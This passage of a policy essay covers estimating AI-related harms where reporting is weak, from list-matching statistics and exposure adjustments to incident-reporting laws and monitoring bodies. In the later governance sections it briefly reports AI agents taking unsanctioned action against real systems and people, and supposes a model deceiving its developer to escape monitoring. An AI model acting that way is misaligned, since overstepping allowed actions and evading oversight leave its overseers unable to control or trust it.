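For private sexual images, helpline and police records are probably a poor pair of lists to compare, since some women use one to avoid the other. It would be better to compare the helpline's list with a random household survey. If the survey reached everyone equally and people answered honestly, it would be as likely to find an obscure case as a notorious one, and differences in how likely cases were to reach the helpline would not bias the estimate. In practice, some victims would not tell an interviewer either.

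No combination of these lists would produce an estimate for the Kano lender, because its refused applicants appear on hardly any of them, leaving no overlap to measure.

### What a first study would need

A first study should probably cover one type of fraud, such as fake videos of public figures promoting investments, in one country over one year. Fact-checkers record each video, while banks record each victim, so their records would rarely match one to one. Counting each scam campaign as one incident would solve this, and staff could match campaigns by the name of the investment scheme, the person in the video and the account that received the money.

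Some of this matching requires private information, such as phone and account numbers. Each organisation could replace these numbers with scrambled codes and send only the codes to an independent team. The team could then find the overlap without learning who the victims were, as long as the codes were hard to reverse.

The study would also need to record how each organisation learned of each case, which is tedious but the best way to separate independent discoveries from referrals. Staff should verify at least a sample from every list, because a false entry that appears on only one list raises the estimate. They should also record how much money each campaign took, to check whether the lists miss small campaigns more often.

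The overlap has to be reasonably large. With 12 shared incidents, the margin of error was about 39 per cent either way. If all the lists were three times as long and shared 36 incidents, it would be about 24 per cent. Those margins cover only chance error and assume the lists are independent. A country with few records would do better to combine several years than to publish a separate figure for each. It could also combine lists. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Modern Slavery* examines this approach for slavery data with little or no overlap.

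With three lists, the researchers can repeat the test that Binette and Steorts used. In the earlier example, the police knew of 50 scams. Of these, the fact-checkers had 15, the helpline had 10 and both had 6, so the two-list formula estimates the police total as 15 × 10 / 6 = 25. That is half the actual total, a clear sign that the fact-checkers' and helpline's lists are related.

Researchers should report the number of known incidents first, then a range of estimated totals for different strengths of dependence between the lists. If the lists share only a few incidents, researchers should publish only the known number and describe it as a minimum.

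## Adjusting counts for AI use and for uneven reporting

Many countries have too few records for overlapping lists to reveal what is missing, so researchers there have to interpret a raw count. That count combines three quantities. Exposure is the amount of AI use or contact that gives harm an opportunity to occur, such as the number of loan applications a model scores. Harm per unit of exposure is how often that use or contact leads to an incident. The reporting rate is the share of those incidents that end up in the record, after the losses at all six filters. The count is their product:

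recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

Each of the three imaginary countries below records 60 incidents in a year.

| Country | AI uses | Incidents per million uses | All incidents | Reporting rate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| B | 10 million | 300 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| C | 150 million | 20 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

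Country B's systems are 15 times as dangerous per use as country A's, while country C's are as safe as A's but used 15 times as much. Nobody could tell the three countries apart by their incident counts.

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) assumes that the true number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ. If each case has probability π of entering the record, the number of recorded cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean πλ. Every pair of λ and π with the same product fits the records equally well, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help distinguish few cases from weak reporting.

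An analyst therefore needs outside information about the reporting rate to estimate how many incidents happened. To tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous or only more common, the analyst also needs outside information about exposure.

### A test against California's crash reports

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions within ten days and the total distance its cars drive each year. Companies that don't comply face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test how well the AIID tracks self-driving incidents.

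The comparison of the two records reportedly covers 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong. In any month, the AIID had at most four incidents, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

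Some of this weakness comes from small numbers. Suppose collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID picked up a random 6 per cent of them. The correlation would be about 0.37, even with a constant reporting rate. These figures are invented, but they suggest that small numbers alone probably don't explain a correlation as low as 0.123.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month into one of six phases, once using the AIID and once using the collision reports. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two classifications matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

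Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the AIID had no incidents. Those months could never match, because no month fell in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase in the collision reports. In the other 39 months, agreement was a little better but still poor, with the phases matching 13 times compared with roughly eight expected by chance. The two records also seem to cover somewhat different crashes, since the AIID includes Tesla crashes under human supervision and some crashes outside California.

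Abraham and colleagues used the mileage figures to adjust for exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles trended downwards. They conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The decline is uncertain, because a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 per cent of the time even if the rate per mile had not changed (p = 0.274).

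Because the statistical methods did badly on AIID data alone, Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts interpret the incidents instead. They tried this and found three turning points: the first recorded incident involving Waymo in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's departure after a crash in October 2023. These events changed how many self-driving cars were on the road, but they don't show whether each car became safer. They are also weak evidence that experts would do well elsewhere, because the team had already analysed the state's figures and no independent panel repeated the exercise.

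California should be one of the easiest places for a news-based database to monitor, because reporters cover self-driving cars closely and in English, and a few well-known companies run the cars. If the AIID cannot track monthly changes there, it is very unlikely to do so in Ghana or Bangladesh. Where no mandatory record exists, analysts should describe a rise in AIID entries as a rise in reports until an outside source supports a stronger claim. The test covers only one kind of harm and only month-to-month changes, so the AIID might still pick up large changes over several years.

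### A weak measure of exposure for deepfakes

No agency requires people to report how many deepfakes they make, so Abraham and colleagues needed a substitute for mileage in their second case, which covered 296 deepfake incidents from the AIID, dating from March 2017 to September 2025. They used stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every two years.

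Their model predicts monthly incident counts from this measure and from Google searches for "deepfake", a proxy for media attention. They treat whatever the model fails to predict as a signal of risk. The signal was low for five years, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the earlier date depends on the adjustment.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. Many people who star a project never use it, and many fraudsters use commercial voice-cloning services that have no GitHub page. Stars also don't show where victims live, so a global total can't be used to compare how many fakes reach people's phones in Lagos and in Oslo.

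Abraham and colleagues repeated the analysis with stars that lost half their value in six or twelve months, and the pattern held. The result therefore doesn't depend on how quickly stars lose value, but this doesn't show that stars track the number of fakes. The researchers acknowledge that their phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, rather than risk adjusted for true exposure.

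They also used judgement in choosing the label. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 was "endemic and mitigated". They called it "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but a reader who sees only the label would think it followed from the data alone.

Such labels can spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post from early 2026 that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

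### Mobile phones and news of violence in Afghanistan

Conflict researchers have faced a similar problem, because the spread of a technology can change both how often something happens and how often it reaches the news. Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, examined claims that mobile phone coverage increases violence. Insurgents can use phones to organise attacks, but witnesses can use them to tell reporters about the attacks. Even if phones only made reporting easier, news-based data would show more violence in areas with phone coverage.

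Weidmann tested this with a military dataset that contained almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, and recorded which had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with phone coverage were more likely to be in the news. When Weidmann used only the attacks that reached the news, phone coverage seemed to increase violence. The effect disappeared with the full military data, according to Weidmann's summary of the study (2015). The abstract of the published article is more cautious and says only that the apparent effect was partly due to better reporting.

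The military data are also an imperfect standard, since soldiers presumably recorded more attacks where they patrolled more often. But their records did not depend on a journalist hearing about an attack, so the errors in them are likely to differ from those in news reports.

Weidmann also proposed a test for places that have no military data. An attack that kills 20 people will probably reach the news with or without phone coverage, but an attack that kills nobody may not. If phones appear to increase small attacks but not large ones, reporting is the likelier explanation. Weidmann found this pattern in an earlier study of phones and violence in Africa. *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) expanded on this work with several sensitivity analyses, at least some of which do not indicate reporting bias.

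Running the severity test on the AIID would take researchers little work. Suppose Africa accounted for 3 per cent of the database's frauds that cost less than $10,000 and 12 per cent of those that cost more than $1 million. This would suggest, but not prove, that the AIID misses small African frauds in particular. Large frauds might instead make up a larger share of all frauds in Africa than elsewhere. The test would also fail for harms that stay hidden however serious they are, such as an armed group's use of chatbots. And with only about 70 African records in the AIID, each severity group would be small.

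The Afghan result is also a reason for caution about internet access, which could increase both harm from AI and the reporting of that harm. A scammer can't send a fake video to someone without a connection, but the same connection lets the victim complain online, where a reporter or fact-checker can find the complaint. If a study finds more AI incidents in African districts with better mobile internet, the cause could be more harm, more reporting, or both.

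### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, then compare the trends. The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the people or things at risk, what exposes them, the harmful event to count, and the period. A question for Kano might be "Among adults in Kano State who receive a voice message from a supposed relative asking for money, how many lose money to a cloned voice each year?"

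The analyst then looks for the best available evidence, which falls into four tiers. The first is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. The second combines several partial sources into one estimate. In the third, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to the fourth tier and abstains. The weakest estimate determines how much confidence to place in the final result.

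If the evidence is good enough, the two trends place the question in one of four categories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" does not mean that total harm is falling. If exposure triples while harm per exposure halves, harm rises by half.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is their estimate of harmful chatbot responses to Americans who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every chatbot and got about 4 million relevant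 conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate that 60 per cent of the responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year. This gave 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of about three, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating".

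Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so harm per exposure is that share averaged over the year. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, on conversations that it described as challenging. If other companies' chatbots improved more slowly, harm per conversation fell by less than this estimate.

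But the estimate does not depend on news reports, so uneven reporting cannot distort it. A team in Nigeria could copy the method if it knew how many Nigerians used chatbots each week. It would have to assume that Nigerians have such conversations as often as OpenAI's users in general, and that chatbots respond as safely in Hausa as in English. The second assumption is doubtful, given the research Iradukunda cites on less safe behaviour in African languages.

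Mengesha and colleagues worked through four other questions, and could classify only one of them.

| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars, US | 537 reports in 2024, 1,021 in 2025 | About 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating (weight of 91%) |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, worldwide | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector | No count of attempted attacks | Unclassifiable |
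| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, US | A few documented cases a year | Share of places using it estimated at 27%, then 32% | Unclassifiable |
| Deepfake investment scams, US | Complaints of all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 | Security companies' figures for loosely related attacks | Unclassifiable |

The question about crashes received the clearest answer, and it is the only one of the four with a compulsory record of harm. The other three lacked clear answers for different reasons. Nobody counts unsuccessful cyberattacks, and the fall in breaches at large firms may only reflect changes in which organisations supplied data. For facial recognition, the evidence included a handful of wrongful arrests a year and about 60,000 federal searches over several years, but the federal figure leaves out the state and local police searches that make up most of the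 total. Investment scams probably became more common, but Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether the number of victims or the number of attempts grew faster.

All of these questions concern either the United States or large financial firms, which keep unusually good records. A team in a country with weaker records should expect to abstain more often. Abstaining can still help if the team publishes which figure was missing, because a survey or a telephone company could supply it.

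### How better reporting creates a false trend

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be reliable even when totals are not. If a database always misses 98 per cent of incidents, that bias cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by another's. They add the condition that the method of measurement stays fixed, and this condition matters a great deal in places where monitoring has just begun. Comparing two years gives:

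change in records = change in true incidents × change in reporting rate

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI incidents one year and 800 the next. If 2 per cent are reported each year, its records fall from 20 to 16, matching the 20 per cent fall in incidents. But suppose the country opens a hotline and trains volunteers, and the reporting rate rises to 6 per cent in the second year. Its records then rise from 20 to 48, an increase of 140 per cent, even though there were fewer incidents.

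| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 800 | × 0.8 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Records | 20 | 48 | × 2.4 |

Even a rise in the reporting rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent would hide the improvement by keeping the number of records at 20. A single active volunteer could cause a change that small, so nobody in a country with weak reporting is likely to notice it.

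A new monitoring programme that works will record incidents that previously went unreported, so AI will look more dangerous in the programme's first years. A minister might conclude that a new safety rule had failed, or a newspaper might report a wave of AI crime. Organisers should warn about this before they publish the first figures, because an explanation given after an alarming headline will sound like an excuse.

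Monitoring programmes can also keep one older source unchanged. If a programme in Kano adds a hotline and people to read Hausa newspapers, it could still run the same search of the same English-language papers every year and publish that count separately. If only the hotline's count then rose, the cause would probably be better reporting. The comparison is imperfect because publicity for the hotline may prompt English-language reporters to cover AI more often. AIM would be a risky choice for the unchanged source because the OECD replaced AIM's method in November 2024.

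Small counts are also hard to interpret because they vary by chance. If the expected number of records stayed at 20 a year, a count of 16 or fewer would still occur about 22 per cent of the time. Even with a stable reporting rate, a fall from 20 to 16 in a single year would therefore be poor evidence that harm had declined.

Staff should also count each incident in the year it happened rather than the year someone reported it. A new hotline will receive complaints about old frauds, which would otherwise look like new ones. Reporting delays can be long even in well-covered fields. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AIID, though the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

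### Measuring how hard people looked

If the reporting rate is unknown, analysts can try to measure reporting effort, meaning how hard people in each place look for incidents. The best-known example is *Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Jones, Patel and colleagues, 2008), which collected 335 cases of a disease newly emerging in people between 1940 and 2004. Most of the hotspots were in the north-eastern United States, western Europe, Japan and south-eastern Australia, which also have many laboratories.

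To study the trend over time, Jones and colleagues measured research effort by the number of articles the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published each year. In effect, they modelled new diseases per article. With this adjustment, new diseases still rose significantly, so more research alone did not seem to explain the increase.

For the map, they measured reporting effort by counting how often each country appeared in the addresses of the journal's authors. They divided the world's land into 18,307 grid cells and modelled whether a new disease had emerged in each one, using population, rainfall, wildlife and reporting effort. They then calculated each cell's risk with reporting effort left out. After this adjustment, the predicted hotspots for diseases from wildlife and for diseases spread by insects and similar carriers were more concentrated in poorer countries at lower latitudes.

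Allen, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Global hotspots and correlates of emerging zoonotic diseases*, updated this work for diseases from wildlife. They measured reporting effort using place names in biomedical articles instead of authors' addresses, which let them estimate it for areas within countries. Without an adjustment for effort, urban land was by far the strongest predictor, accounting for 30.6 per cent of the model's predictive power. After the adjustment, no predictor accounted for more than about 8 per cent, and the estimated risk shifted towards tropical forests.

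The adjustment can therefore change the map substantially, so its quality is very important. Allen and colleagues' adjusted model scored 0.64 on a test where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a result they call low to moderate. The measure of effort can also depend partly on the disease itself. *Global Distribution of Outbreaks of Water-Associated Infectious Diseases* measured effort by the number of articles about each country and found that this number correlated strongly with outbreaks. More research may uncover more outbreaks, but scientists also write more articles about countries with many outbreaks. In the second case, dividing by the number of articles would remove some of the real difference in risk.

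For AI, one possible measure of reporting effort is the number of articles about AI in a country's press. Allaham and colleagues collected such articles for six countries through GDELT, a database of world news, though they did not use them to adjust incident counts. Suppose one country has 200 recorded incidents and 10,000 articles about AI, and another has five incidents and 100 articles. The first has 40 times as many incidents, but the second has 2.5 times as many per article. If reporters in the second country write little about AI because few people there use it, the adjustment would wrongly make the country look dangerous.

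Stoner and colleagues used a more careful method to study how the reporting rate for tuberculosis varied across 557 small regions of Brazil. Doctors there must report every case, but the surveillance system still misses some. WHO estimated that it detected 91, 84 and 87 per cent of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

One equation predicts true cases from unemployment, urbanisation, crowded housing and the share of indigenous people. A second predicts the reporting rate from the share of patients who started treatment within a day, a sign of how well resourced the local programme is. The average reporting rate came from the WHO estimates, because the counts alone could not provide it. The regions slowest to start treatment had about two-thirds the reporting rate of the fastest. Tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

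Stoner and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. Its 95 per cent ranges usually contained the true counts, unless the analyst was both very confident and badly wrong about the average reporting rate. They warn that the analyst has to decide whether a variable affects the number of cases or the chance that someone reports them, because the model cannot determine this by itself. A wrong decision can distort the result.

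This decision would be particularly hard for AI incidents. *Characteristics of the 100 largest modern zoonotic disease outbreaks* cites evidence that countries with more internet users and greater press freedom are more likely to report outbreaks. Internet use would be a poor choice for the reporting equation because it also increases exposure to AI. Press freedom is probably better, though governments that restrict the press may also use more facial recognition.

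The larger obstacle is the lack of an AI equivalent to WHO's estimates for Brazil. Without an outside estimate of the average reporting rate, an analyst could at best compare regions, but not say how many incidents any of them had.

### Surveys that estimate the reporting rate

A household survey can estimate the reporting rate for harms that victims recognise. Suppose a district has 200,000 adults, and its police recorded 600 frauds last year that involved a suspected fake voice or video. Interviewers question a random sample of 1,000 adults and find 30 victims, three of whom went to the police. The reporting rate is 10 per cent, so multiplying the police figure by 10 gives 6,000 victims.

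The multiplier is very imprecise because it depends on three people. A 95 per cent interval for the reporting rate runs from about 2 to 27 per cent, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 4 to 47. With ten times as many respondents and the same proportions, the interval for the multiplier would be roughly 7 to 15. Real surveys usually interview several households in the same village, which makes the intervals wider.

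The survey also estimates the number of victims directly. Thirty victims among 1,000 adults is 3 per cent, or 6,000 people in the district, with an interval of about 4,000 to 8,500. This is far more precise than the multiplier's estimate. The multiplier is useful mainly for months or neighbouring districts that the survey didn't cover, if people were about equally likely to go to the police in those months or districts.

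The survey could estimate all three parts of the identity if it also asked whether respondents had received a suspicious voice message or video asking for money. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 respondents had. Then 20 per cent of adults were exposed, 15 per cent of those lost money, and 10 per cent of the victims reported it. For 200,000 adults, this gives 40,000 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 600 police reports, the number on file. If a second survey a year later found that 20 per cent of victims went to the police, the district would know that reports could double without any rise in fraud.

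False answers can cause large errors when victims are rare. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 respondents are true victims, but 1 per cent of the others wrongly say yes, perhaps because the fraud happened two years ago. The survey again finds about 30 victims. If three of the true victims went to the police, the correct multiplier is 6.7 rather than 10. Victims who are too ashamed to tell an interviewer make the multiplier too low, because they probably did not tell the police either. Like village volunteers, respondents can only describe what happened, so the survey counts suspected AI cases.

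Mengesha and colleagues cite a finding that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. This implies multiplying complaints by about 20 to estimate the number of victims. Doing so for FBI complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the agency associates with synthetic media gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

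These totals are very rough. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and cover all kinds of consumer fraud. People who lose their savings to a cryptocurrency scheme may be more likely to complain than people who lose $40, which would make the multiplier too high. But the 4.8 per cent includes complaints to organisations other than the FBI, which would make the multiplier too low. Using the same multiplier for both years also leaves the trend unchanged, so it cannot correct a false trend.

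An American multiplier would be unreliable in Nigeria or Pakistan, where victims have different reasons to avoid the police. Kenya's national health survey already asks women about violence through technology, so it would be well suited to estimating a local multiplier. Interviewers could ask women who had experienced such violence whether they had told the police, a helpline or nobody. The share who told the police would give the reporting rate for police records, and the share who told a helpline would give the rate for helpline records. Analysts could use these rates in a model like the Brazilian one to estimate how reporting varies between counties.

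Investigators can't calculate a multiplier for the Kano lender, because its rejected applicants don't know that a model treated them unfairly. A survey could still ask people about their loan applications, their repayment history and where they live. If good payers in one district were refused far more often than good payers elsewhere, investigators would have a reason to run a paired test, even if nobody had complained.

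## Laws and institutions for monitoring where reporting is weak

A household survey might show that lenders in one district of Kano refuse reliable payers unusually often, but only a public body with legal powers can make those lenders open their records. Few countries require anyone to report AI incidents, and the strictest laws apply in places that already have courts, newspapers and regulators to catch failures.

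### Who must report today

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty. *Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but ten if someone died and two if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. Breaches of fundamental rights law also count as serious incidents. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

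Few of these reports are likely to be filed before December 2027. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponed rules are the first three sections of the act's third chapter, which include the test for what is high-risk but not Article 73. The new date for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until then, it is unclear which systems the reporting duty covers in practice.

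Under the same amending law, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually have to report to the European Union's central AI Office instead of a national authority.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish anonymised totals every year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

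*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that China has required generative AI services since 2023 to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The requirement serves censorship as well as safety.

Elsewhere, there are very few such laws and institutions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. It found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of them: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Since these include Canada and Switzerland, the legal gap isn't confined to poorer countries.

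The survey recorded four things about each reporting duty: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Of the 27 reporting provisions in the survey, 19 had no stated consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample had a binding reporting duty in force. The survey covers only general-purpose AI, so a Nigerian lender with a simple scoring model might still have duties under banking or data protection law.

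India, Brazil and Kenya have each gone part of the way.

| Country | Adopted | Proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| India | Online platforms must report certain offences in material they carry, or lose their legal protection; guidance from the cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, sets a six-hour deadline for some incidents involving AI | A national AI incident database with no penalties for those who report |
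| Brazil | Courts must report harmful events involving their own use of generative AI within 72 hours | A general AI bill that would place reporting duties on providers, in Congress since 2023 |
| Kenya | No binding duty | A reporting channel, promised in the 2025 national strategy; an AI bill, still in committee, would create a commissioner with enforcement powers |

Brazil's rule for courts is the only one outside the EU with both a deadline and a consequence. But under this rule one part of the state reports to another, so nobody outside government can use it to hold anyone to account.

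Reporting an incident also does little for a victim who has nowhere to seek a remedy. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025 and lists redress among ten priorities for the next phase of AI governance. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies, and 18 per cent required governments to disclose the algorithms they use. Where countries in the Global South had a framework for responsible AI, the index found evidence of implementation in 45 per cent of cases. People can't challenge a decision by a system they don't know about, so disclosure may have to come before redress.

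### Model risks and deployment harms

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that most international safety work measures what models can do, such as deceive people or assist a biological attack, while many harms in Africa come from how institutions deploy AI. Orembo's examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers, welfare systems with no appeal, and medical translation in untested languages. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because the tests do not cover the lender, the welfare office or the local language.

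Orembo also argues that safety rules assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and an active press. In a country without those institutions, a company's transparency report that might lead to a lawsuit in Toronto may have no effect.

Those who focus on models reply that a model acquires a dangerous ability when a company trains it, and every product built on the model inherits that ability. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A developer's choice of training data and safeguards determines whether a model can produce them, and the images can then appear wherever people have access to the model. Developers can test for an ability before release, but a harmful use becomes visible only after someone has tried it, and the first incident involving a biological weapon could kill thousands of people.

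There is also recent evidence that models can act dangerously without a malicious user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

Iradukunda gives reasons for African countries to care about such risks themselves. Boko Haram got around the safeguards of widely available models, and groups elsewhere could copy its methods. Islamic State's branch in Somalia has already tested commercial drones and shared what it learned with other branches. Safeguards that fail in an African language also fail for anyone abroad who speaks it.

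Orembo's criticism applies more to safety institutes than to national law. Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 concern a use and only 24 a capability. But those rules rarely specify who should look for violations, and 56 per cent include no method for detecting them. Deployment harms therefore get much more attention in legislation than in monitoring.

The definition a monitor uses determines which events it looks for. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The table applies three definitions to four events. The answers are interpretations, not legal rulings.

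| Event | California's SB 53 | EU Article 73, once it fully applies | OECD incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit model rejects reliable payers from one district | No | Yes, if it breaches fundamental rights law | Yes |
| A trader loses savings to a cloned voice | No | Probably not, because voice cloning is not on the high-risk list | Yes |
| An armed group uses a chatbot to plan an attack that kills ten people | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if someone can show the link |
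| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk | No | No, though it may be a hazard |

A team using California's definition would need access to developers' internal records, while a team using the OECD's definition would interview borrowers and read local newspapers. Nigeria has no frontier developer, so a team using California's definition there would have almost nothing to examine and could truthfully report that it had found no critical incidents.

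A national monitor in such a country should therefore start with harm to people, and pass on any evidence of dangerous model behaviour to the developer and to safety institutes abroad. The two kinds of risk often overlap. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. The mistranslation is a flaw in the model, but a nurse who speaks the language may be the first to notice it.

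### Who could run the monitoring

None of the main proposals seems to have a published budget, so only rough comparisons of cost are possible.

Iradukunda urges African governments to invest in national monitoring. A national body could obtain complaints from the police and other agencies, and a law could let it demand a lender's records. But such a body would often have to monitor the state's own AI systems. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 of 135 countries had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights. An office under the interior ministry is unlikely to search thoroughly for wrongful arrests that result from police cameras.

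Using an existing regulator would probably cost less than creating a new body. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* proposes that India give the task to its telecoms regulator or to the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body within government. The chosen agency would keep a confidential repository of incidents, set a standard reporting form and penalise companies that failed to report serious incidents. Avinash Agarwal, who co-wrote the proposal, has worked at the Centre, so the suggestion is not fully impartial.

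Existing channels can miss AI incidents because of what triggers a report. Indian telecoms companies must report security incidents affecting critical infrastructure within six hours, but if an algorithm gives one group of customers slower service, there may be no security breach to report. The proposal would fix this for telecoms by widening the definition, but banking, welfare and every other sector would each need their own amendment.

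An amendment to existing reporting rules can be small. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, has guidance telling financial firms to file a report when a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes, so officials can later find the AI cases among other reports. A central bank in West Africa could issue similar instructions about cloned voices without waiting for an AI law.

Orembo favours a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could staff an advanced testing centre alone. Sharing an institute makes most sense for scarce skills. Hausa speakers live in several West African countries, so one laboratory could test deepfake detectors in Hausa for all of them. A regional office could also notice when the same vendor's system fails in three countries. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining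 reports in this way. But Orembo's institute would mainly evaluate AI systems, and a continental office would still depend on people in each country to find incidents. It would also need governments to cooperate when their own systems were at fault.

Agarwal and Nene propose a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU would help countries agree on common reporting rules, with priority for developing countries. It already encourages countries to set up cyber-incident teams. Common forms would make Kenyan and Indian records comparable, but they would not help countries detect incidents, and a country with nobody to fill them in would gain little. Governments negotiating the rules could also define incidents in a way that leaves out harms caused by governments.

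Civil society groups could start soonest because they need no new law. Iradukunda asks local researchers, journalists and organisations to document incidents and submit them to the AIID, and Orembo notes that such groups often encounter harms long before formal systems do. They can also investigate the state, but they cannot force anyone to hand over records, and their funding is unreliable. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* describes the existing databases as dependent on volunteers and irregular donations.

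CSET recommends that the United States combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public. This combination seems even more useful where institutions are weak, because each channel is likely to fail some of the time. Local groups could find cases, a regulator could demand records and a regional laboratory could examine difficult recordings. The main risk is that each would assume another was investigating, so one office has to be responsible for the list of open cases.

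### Whether the money should go to remedy

A legal aid lawyer in Kano could reasonably object that getting victims their money back matters more than adding another entry to a database. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' index, the foundation president Vilas Dhar similarly complains that funders across the field prefer measurable, uncontroversial work and are slower to pay for redress and independent oversight.

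Monitoring can lead to remedies for people who would never have complained. In a hypothetical example, one salary pays for either a caseworker who resolves 60 complaints a year or an investigator who looks for patterns. If the investigator has a one-in-ten chance each year of exposing a lender that then compensates 600 people, both help 60 people a year on average. The investigator would help more people if the pattern affected more of them, and far fewer if no court or regulator could make the lender pay.

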